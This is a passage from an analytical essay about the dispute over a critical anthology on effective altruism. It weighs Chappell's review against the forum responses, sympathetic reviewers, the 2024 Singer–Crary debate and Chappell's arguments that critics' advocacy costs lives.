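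Ben West, another commenter, thought the quotation fairer than Halteman allowed. The quoted worry matches one of the reservations about EA that Halteman raises at the start of his chapter. Halteman then makes it concrete over several paragraphs about the damage industrial farming does to communities of colour, and West took him to be recommending that EA diversify away from food technology. West offered an analogy in which someone wonders whether Keith is good at Scrabble, gives many pages of evidence and suggests sending him to the world championship. West would conclude that the writer thought Keith was good.

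West is probably right about which way the chapter leans, but this doesn't help Chappell much. Chappell had complained that Halteman gave no argument, and West's defence is that Halteman gave several paragraphs of argument. Halteman was also an odd target for a review that mocks anti-capitalist righteousness. He said he hoped EA and grassroots activism could strengthen each other, and admitted he was a little confused about what his essay was doing. His father, an economist, had helped convince him that capitalism is the best answer to scarcity so far. He was also excited about the Good Food Institute, which promotes the kind of technology he had supposedly condemned.

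One misreading doesn't show that the other quotations are unfair. A commenter called tailcalled said they had spot-checked the review against the book and the review didn't hold up very well, but gave no examples.

### Kinder readings

Other commenters offered more charitable readings of passages Chappell had mocked or passed over. Adams writes that Singer and Sebo flourish as academics because a white supremacist, patriarchal society pushes others down. Chappell mocks this by asking whether treading on the oppressed is part of Singer's daily writing routine. A commenter called Alex319 suggested that Adams is talking about competition. If discrimination holds back people whose ideas are just as good, the people it doesn't hold back will do better than they otherwise would. This is surely closer to what she means, and it is plausible about academics in general. It is harder to say whether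 Singer in particular would be less prominent in a fairer world, and Chappell is right to ask for some support.

David Mathers defended a passage in Srinivasan's foreword, where she finds it striking that EA has found nothing very worthwhile in much older movements for the rights of workers, women, people of colour, animals and others. Mathers noted that most effective altruists are liberal or centre-left, so they probably believe that these movements achieved a great deal. He asked why they now act as if such movements had little to offer, and suggested that the movements might have stopped working or that effective altruists might be biased against the people in them. He thought there were good answers, and he partly doubted the premise, since the EA-aligned funder Open Philanthropy had given money to criminal justice reform. Chappell called it a "fair point", but thought it a bad sign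 for a book if its best part was a foreword by someone else.

Chris Leong offered an explanation that doesn't involve prejudice. In Leong's account, effective altruists who insist on strong evidence avoid politics because its effects are hard to evaluate, while those who are happy to take risks have mostly moved to preventing human extinction. That leaves few people to work on the politics of poverty. But this doesn't justify the gap, and avoiding politics because its effects are hard to evaluate is close to the measurability bias that Crary complains about.

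Jason made the most ambitious attempt to improve the critics' case, and an effective altruist can accept all of his points without giving up any principles. In global health, he argued, EA supplies a small share of the money, so governments and other foundations can still fund different approaches. In farmed animal advocacy it may supply a large share, though he wasn't sure how large, and its judgement could displace everyone else's. A rich funder can also go ahead with a harmful project that a wider group of activists would have stopped. He advised anyone entering a small field with a lot of money to consult the people already working there and listen carefully to what they think might go wrong.

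Strengthening an opponent's case in this way before answering it is called steelmanning, and commenters disagreed about whether it is a good habit. A user called JWS, who disliked most of the book, welcomed attempts at it. Pablo objected that some views don't deserve it, that it corrects one bias by adding another, and that the improved argument may not resemble what the author meant. He preferred the ideological Turing test, in which you try to state a view so well that its supporters would take you for one of them. JP Addison thought steelmanning was fine here because readers were already getting something out of the book's complaint about measurability. Another user, freedomandutility, called it a bad way to understand your critics but a useful way to test your own ideas.

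Pablo's worry about resemblance is legitimate, and Jason warned that the contributors might not accept his version. Halteman, one of the contributors, did accept it at least in part, replying that he had "learned a ton about my own concerns" from it. Chappell's mistake about Halteman was unrelated to steelmanning, and he could have avoided it just by quoting the sentence from the beginning.

### More sympathetic reviewers

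David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, was already giving the anthology a more patient reading on his blog. Thorstad (2024) explains in *Blog update* that he wants to use academic research to drive positive change in and around the EA movement. He is sceptical of longtermism but sympathetic to consequentialism and to maximising expected value, so he shares more of Chappell's philosophy than most of the contributors do. His series on the book began in February 2023 with Srinivasan's foreword and went on to de Lima's account of colonialism in Brazilian animal advocacy and Adams's ethics of care. JWS thought de Lima's chapter was the best of those he had read, and recommended Thorstad's charitable account of it.

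In a comment on Chappell's review, Thorstad asked people to tone down the rhetoric and explain why a reasonable person might take either side. Chappell said he appreciated the series and would recommend it over the book.

Pettigrew does some of the weighing that Chappell found lacking. Adams thinks that Singer was obviously right to pay for his mother's care when she had Alzheimer's disease, and that Singer misunderstood his own reasons when he later said it was probably not the best use of his money. Pettigrew, who watched his grandmother spend her last ten years in a nursing home, sympathizes with this view. But he calculates that five years of care at £800 a week costs about £200,000, enough by EA estimates to prevent the deaths of fifty children. He allows that Singer may have been entitled to spend the money on his mother, but understands why Singer had doubts given the cost.

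Pettigrew also denies the editors' claim that EA is committed to strict impartiality. Even if you care about your own family a hundred times as much as about strangers, saving a stranger's child outweighs a better family holiday, so long as the child's life is worth more than a hundred such improvements.

Pettigrew still thinks effective altruists can learn from the book. They put great effort into estimating how to improve people's well-being and much less into asking people what they want, although GiveWell long recommended GiveDirectly, which simply gives people cash. Calculating expected value also requires a list of ways the future might go, and longtermists have taken many of their scenarios from science fiction and from a few prominent or loud voices. Liberation movements have thought hard about other ways to organise a society, and Pettigrew expects they could suggest possibilities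 longtermists have missed. He mainly regrets that the contributors briefly repeat the same worries in chapter after chapter, when a few of those worries deserved a full treatment.

Weltman is closer to Chappell. He finds that many contributors barely engage with EA's arguments, that some hardly offer arguments of their own, and that their discussions of EA writing are sometimes uncharitable. The contributors overlook papers by Pummer and others that anticipated many of their objections. Yet Weltman considers those objections important, and he finds six chapters broader and generally more precise than the rest, including Halteman's, Adams's and Gruen's. Gruen's chapter, which Pettigrew calls excellent, is mainly about the choice between reform and revolution, but Chappell's review mentions only its remark about MacAskill and its lament that EA marginalises committed activists.

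## The demand for an alternative and the costs of criticism

Most contributors to the anthology think EA's money should go somewhere else. Since 2022 Chappell has asked critics where it should go and what would happen to the people it helps now. In July 2024 he raised part of this with Crary on the radio.

### Why are there no rival movements?

In his June 2022 post on the shortage of moral optimizers, Chappell says some people dislike EA because they aren't very altruistic. Others like the idea and want the movement to do better, and he thinks effective altruists generally welcome their advice. He is puzzled by critics who say they share EA's concern for others but consider the movement ineffective, cultish or a cover for political complacency.

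If many people sincerely believed that, he argues, some of them would have started a movement of their own. It would have to treat helping a thousand people as much more important than helping ten, and choose its activities by their results. He couldn't find one. He suspects that many hostile critics care less about the general good than they say, or don't act on that concern, and that their criticism gives everyone else an excuse to do nothing.

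Chappell also imagined a rival to effective altruism, which might put local organising first, appeal to solidarity, or expect more from revolution and less from technical programmes. He wondered whether existing political movements already fit this description, on the theory that people do the most good when they don't aim at it directly. He doubted it because, although nobody should calculate before every decision, it would be a strange coincidence if never calculating produced the best results.

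The lack of rivals to EA is weaker evidence than Chappell thinks. One commenter on the EA Forum pointed out that part of the animal movement, and the people working on AI safety, were already choosing causes by their importance before EA absorbed them. Another named a possible rival, the animal rights group Direct Action Everywhere, whose members could reasonably call effective altruists complacent. A third asked why someone who thinks EA is a cult would found a competing one, and added that EA's money draws talented people away from neighbouring fields. Crary answered in the 2024 debate that public health officials and development experts were doing this work before EA came along. A critic can support those officials and experts without founding a new movement.

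Crary rejects the aim of doing the "most good", so she isn't really one of the critics who puzzle Chappell. But he also argues that people can promote any values more or less effectively, and that broader challenge does apply to her. In a footnote to his paper, Chappell mentions "Effective Justice", an idea that Pummer developed with the philosopher Roger Crisp, as an optimising movement that so far exists only in theory. Activists could start such a movement now without measuring everything by well-being, though they would have to compare injustices and decide which to tackle first.

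### Why Chappell thinks everyone should prioritise

Chappell expects people with very different values to accept some form of prioritising, because sending the same donation to a better charity usually costs nothing extra. Giving more does cost the giver something, which is a natural excuse for not doing it. He therefore finds it harder to excuse a poor choice of charity than a small donation.

He also considers whether spreading help across groups is fairer because it gives everybody a chance. He replies that it may not give everybody a chance, since that depends on how a charity picks people within each group. He adds that if chances matter, luck already decides who lives where help is cheap. The second reply isn't very convincing, because a child born where schooling is expensive has already been unlucky once and could fairly object to losing out again for the same reason.

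Prioritising can mean paying more for each unit of help. Chappell allows that a small core of educated people might greatly improve a country's prospects. If so, the first hundred school places in South Sudan could do more good than another thousand in Bangladesh, and someone trying to do the most good should pay for them.

Revolution is the hardest case. In 2015 Srinivasan asked how anyone could put a value and a probability on achieving an unrecognisably different world. Chappell answers, without insisting on a written calculation, that someone who has no idea whether a revolution would do more good than harm has little reason to join one, and even less reason to do so instead of saving a life.

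### Moral misdirection

*A trilogy on anti-philanthropic misdirection* (Chappell, 2024) collects three posts about what Chappell considers irresponsible criticism. His main idea is that you can mislead people by telling them only truths. For example, someone who reports every crime by an immigrant, and nothing else about immigrants, can mislead their audience without saying anything false. Chappell calls this moral misdirection, and says public communicators should instead try to improve the "importance-weighted accuracy" of their audience's beliefs.

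Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader is 90 per cent confident of one truth, that bed nets save many lives, and 10 per cent confident of another, that some people use them for fishing. An article about the fishing then makes the reader 90 per cent confident of the second truth but only 50 per cent confident of the first. The reader's average confidence has risen from 50 to 70 per cent. But if the first truth is ten times as important, the weighted average has fallen from about 83 to 54 per cent.

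Chappell singles out Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford who had recently published "The Deaths of Effective Altruism" in *WIRED*. By Chappell's account, Wenar suggests asking effective altruists how many people they have killed, lists harms that aid can do, and criticises GiveWell for not showing the harms of its top charities prominently enough. Wenar also says he isn't against all aid, which he compares to a medicine with side effects. Chappell compares Wenar's article to one called "Deaths from Vaccines" that lists rare complications and hardly mentions the disease. He thinks a critic who agrees that well-chosen giving does a great deal of good should say so at the beginning and the end.

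The comparison works if the benefits of GiveWell's charities are as large and as certain as those of vaccines, and for bed nets the evidence is strong. But drug companies have to list side effects, and asking a charity evaluator to disclose harms in a similar way isn't dishonest, provided the evaluator also describes the benefits. Chappell's rule also gives critics less guidance when they dispute the most important truth itself. He recognises this, and says that anyone who thinks well-chosen giving isn't worthwhile should argue for that openly.

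Chappell didn't entirely follow his own advice about tone. He had called Wenar's way of reasoning "very obviously biased, stupid, and harmful: a plain force for evil". A commenter on *A trilogy on anti-philanthropic misdirection* said this would seem hypocritical in a post that complained about hostile critics. He changed the wording to "systematically biased" and "a plain force for ill". In March 2025, in *Richard Y Chappell's Quick takes*, he announced another post on Wenar, about whether Wenar's attack on MacAskill as a philosopher had been reasonable.

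According to Crooked Timber's *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024), Pettigrew's piece on the controversy partly rehabilitates EA as an imperfect tool that should take more account of local knowledge but still lets people do something about terrible suffering.

### The debate of 10 July 2024

Crary cited Wenar in her opening statement against Singer. She was concerned that randomised controlled trials "or similar" don't guarantee that a programme will work in real life, that effective altruists neglect justice movements, that they reinforce the status quo while spending huge sums with little accountability, and that many of them have turned to longtermism.

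In Open to Debate's *Does the Effective Altruism Movement Get Giving Right?*, Singer replies that the alternative to gathering evidence is to use resources haphazardly. His example of what goes wrong without evidence is the PlayPump, a merry-go-round meant to pump water while children played on it. The children got bored, and the women who fetched the water had to push it round themselves, which was harder than using an ordinary pump. If bed nets might be used for fishing, he says, researchers should find out how often that happens and weigh the harm against the deaths prevented.

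Crary answered that she was "not critical of randomized control trials" and thought of them as something like a gold standard. She argued that turning a trial result into a working programme takes other kinds of expertise, and that GiveWell's founders had started without it. Singer pointed out that experienced researchers run the trials in the places where people have malaria, and that GiveWell collects their results. When GiveWell's head of communications asked whether the real issue was overconfidence, Singer agreed that early effective altruists may have been too confident. Crary said she hadn't meant any particular criticism of GiveWell, except perhaps of its beginnings.

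Crary and Singer also disagreed, without naming sources, about whether companies keep their cage-free pledges. Crary said they often failed to, while Singer recalled a recent study that found compliance above 90 per cent.

Chappell then asked each of them about the greatest moral risk of their advocacy. Singer mentioned Angus Deaton's worry that aid lets governments neglect their own people's healthcare, but said he would need very strong evidence before stopping aid for that reason. Chappell had answered Deaton in a footnote the month before, citing a study from rural Bangladesh. In the study, even villagers who could barely read judged their leaders shrewdly, and a simple information campaign countered any bad effect of aid on accountability.

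Chappell asked Crary whether she worried about the possible effect of "anti-effectiveness advocacy". The host, John Donvan, asked if he meant that people might give less. Chappell said "Roughly", and added that they might also make less effort to give effectively. Crary said she couldn't quite answer, because the question presupposed a notion of effectiveness that she thinks is too narrow. She gave the example of women trying to change laws that take away their family's possessions after a divorce or a husband's death. She said EA's metrics can't capture such work, and she wanted a "bigger tent" with room for it.

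The next day Chappell called this "a politician-style non-response" that didn't acknowledge trade-offs. He said he had been trying to find out whether it worried Crary that fewer donations to malaria charities could mean more children dying. The question as broadcast doesn't mention malaria or children, so she was answering a more abstract question than his account suggests.

His account is inaccurate in other ways. He puts "abolished" in quotation marks, but in the transcript and in the prepared statement on her website, Crary says that EA should be "abandoned". People can abandon a movement by leaving it, whereas abolishing it sounds like a government's job. He also says her core definition of EA seemed to be that it can't consider any evidence except RCTs. But she said "or similar", and later that effective altruists want evidence they can identify by methods like those of the natural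 sciences. That is wider than RCTs, though still narrower than what Chappell and Singer defend.

Much of Chappell's complaint still holds, though. He says Crary told Singer, in effect, that if he was being reasonable he couldn't be speaking for EA, and she did say nearly that. She called Singer's views "really, really reasonable" but unlike what EA had been, and said in closing that the big tent he described "is not Effective Altruism anymore". This makes EA very hard to defend against her, because any improvement counts as a departure from it.

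The moral-risk question can also be asked without the word "effectiveness", which Crary objected to. One can ask whether a critic worries that some listeners will stop giving to malaria charities because of what the critic says, and that children will die as a result. Nobody needs welfare economics to understand that question. Crary had just declined to criticise GiveWell, so she could have told listeners to keep supporting its charities whatever they thought of the movement. Instead, she said she wanted to direct her students to "more meaningful projects".

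Crary refused the question because she objected to its idea of effectiveness. *Alice Crary's Bad Criticisms Of Effective Altruism*, an EA Forum post that draws on Chappell's longer review of the debate, instead says she refused because the question presupposed that she was wrong. The post makes a better point about her conclusion, arguing that if EA neglects justice movements, it should change its priorities, but that this is no reason to abandon something that has saved so many lives. One commenter thought the author had "found a strawperson to beat up on" and would have preferred an attempt to trace the origins of Crary's arguments.

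### How many deaths?

In his paper, Chappell makes the accusation that he left out of the broadcast question. He says that political opponents of EA "have very likely caused the deaths of a great many children". He explains in a footnote that he means only that the children would have lived if those opponents had acted differently.

In October 2023, Chappell looked up GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life, which was about $5,000. Suppose that criticism leads donors to withdraw $1 million from GiveWell's top charities. At that rate, about 200 more people would die. If the donors spent the money on holidays, little would offset those deaths. If they gave it to a charity that saves a life for every $50,000, it would prevent 20 deaths, leaving a net loss of 180 lives.

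Now suppose the money goes to a campaign like the one Crary described, and that it raises the chance of passing a property law by ten percentage points. If the law would protect 100,000 women from losing their homes, the campaign protects 10,000 women on average. If saving a young child adds about 60 years of life, saving 200 children adds 12,000 years. To match that, the campaign would have to give each woman the equivalent of 1.2 years, which seems possible for someone who would otherwise be destitute. If the campaign raised the chance by only one point, each woman would have to gain 12 years, which is much harder to believe. All of these figures except GiveWell's are invented, but the example shows that a critic could meet Chappell's challenge and what sort of evidence it would take.

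The calculation applies only to money that would have gone to charities like those GiveWell recommends. No children die because a grant moves from a cage-free campaign to a sanctuary. The forum user titotal also pointed out that persuading an effective altruist to give to AI safety instead of GiveWell takes the same money away from fighting malaria, and he thought this deserved the same scrutiny. Chappell writes in his paper that many people expect the more speculative causes to do even more good, but a political activist could make the same kind of claim.

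Chappell has no evidence of how much money the critics have diverted. Diverting only $5,000 would mean one more death, so some effect is plausible. One commenter on his trilogy imagined a family that earns $100,000 and goes without holidays to give away a tenth. Such a family might welcome permission to stop, and at GiveWell's figure its donations save about two children a year. But by far the largest donor to GiveWell's charities in 2022 was Open Philanthropy, which gave $350 million and is unlikely to change its mind because of a book of critical essays. Brennan.W, a commenter on Chappell's paper, objected that the accusation lumps all political opponents together and makes a very large claim without support.

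"Caused" is also misleading here, because in Chappell's sense an advertisement that persuades a donor to buy a new car instead of giving has caused deaths too. His actual complaint is that the critics are reckless, in that they discourage people from giving without asking what harm that will do or showing that something else would do more good. He accepts that a critic with good grounds for preferring the alternative would be right to speak up. He also points out that EA organisations paid $120,000 in prizes for the best criticism of their work.

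Some critics might say that EA's ideas do harm even if they are true, for example by giving the wealthy moral cover. Chappell replies that we should be very reluctant to suppress true moral claims for political reasons, and that denouncing EA also gives moral cover to comfortable people who would rather not donate. He may be right about some of these people, but this doesn't answer the original worry, since both effects could be real.

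### What the critics would fund

Critics do name alternatives, but they have offered little evidence of what these achieve:

- Legal reform. Crary's property-law example names no country or campaign and gives no results.
- Grassroots work on food and farming. Crary mentioned groups in the Global South and efforts to bring healthy plant-based food to poor parts of American cities, and said that EA-guided funders often judged such work ineffective. Singer admitted that he didn't know much about the groups, but thought they sounded like "a great idea" and expected effective altruists to support them if they had some prospect of success.
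- Vegan outreach in Black communities, such as Sanders's, whose results she thinks outsiders can't judge.
- Sanctuaries. Their results are easy to see, but on a small scale.
- Mass protest. Crary named the school climate strikes of Fridays for Future and the protests at Standing Rock against an oil pipeline, and said that neither seemed to be on effective altruists' radar.

In the debate, Gruen explained the lack of evidence by saying that a project nobody has tried can't show results and may need money before it can produce any. Singer answered that funders can still estimate its chances of success. Past movements can help them do this, and Chappell counts the record of civil rights activism as evidence. It is odd that Crary and her co-editors don't argue from the record of the movements they admire.

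Activists could also fairly ask to be judged by the same standard as longtermists, since EA funders pay for attempts to prevent human extinction that have no track record. Chappell accepts the principle, and says that political donations can count as effective philanthropy if there is good reason to believe they will do good. But he finds EA's anti-capitalist critics "absurdly overconfident" about their preferred politics. Titotal thought this was too sweeping, because universal healthcare doesn't deserve the same suspicion as overthrowing the government for communism.

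Crary would probably object to weighing a property law against 200 children, because she thinks it is a mistake to rank such different things by the "most good". There may be no common unit for comparing them, but people often make choices without one, as when a council has to decide between a library and a women's refuge. They can still say what they are giving up and why they think the choice is worth it, which is all that Chappell's question about moral risk requires.

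### Do the critics have only "insinuation"?

A reader of Chappell's paper asked for a similar article arguing against EA's principles. Chappell replied that he suspected none could exist, because "insinuation and 'political' critique is all that the critics have got", but that he would love to be proven wrong.

Brennan.W came back three months later with a long list of critical writing, sorted by whether it attacks EA's principles or its practice. He put *Against 'Effective Altruism'* among the works that attack its principles. He also questioned Chappell's view that academics should judge claims by their epistemic merits, not their practical consequences. He wrote that he would start to doubt EA's ideas if people who applied them in many situations did worse on average than people with other moral outlooks.

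Such a result would be a strong reason not to join the movement or use its methods, and by Chappell's own principles, people already doing so should stop. It wouldn't show that doing less good is better than doing more. So political criticism can matter a great deal to anyone deciding what to do, even if it doesn't refute his principles.

Another commenter, lastmistborn, complained that effective altruists answer criticism by diluting their philosophy until it is hard to distinguish from any other philanthropy. Crary made much the same point in the debate when she asked what was "left distinctive" about EA. Singer said that before GiveWell nobody had rated charities by their impact on the ground. Chappell answers that hardly anyone acts on EA's principles, however obvious they sound.

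Chappell is wrong that the critics have nothing else. Crary's objection to the detached standpoint is an argument about principle, and he had quoted part of it in his review six months earlier.
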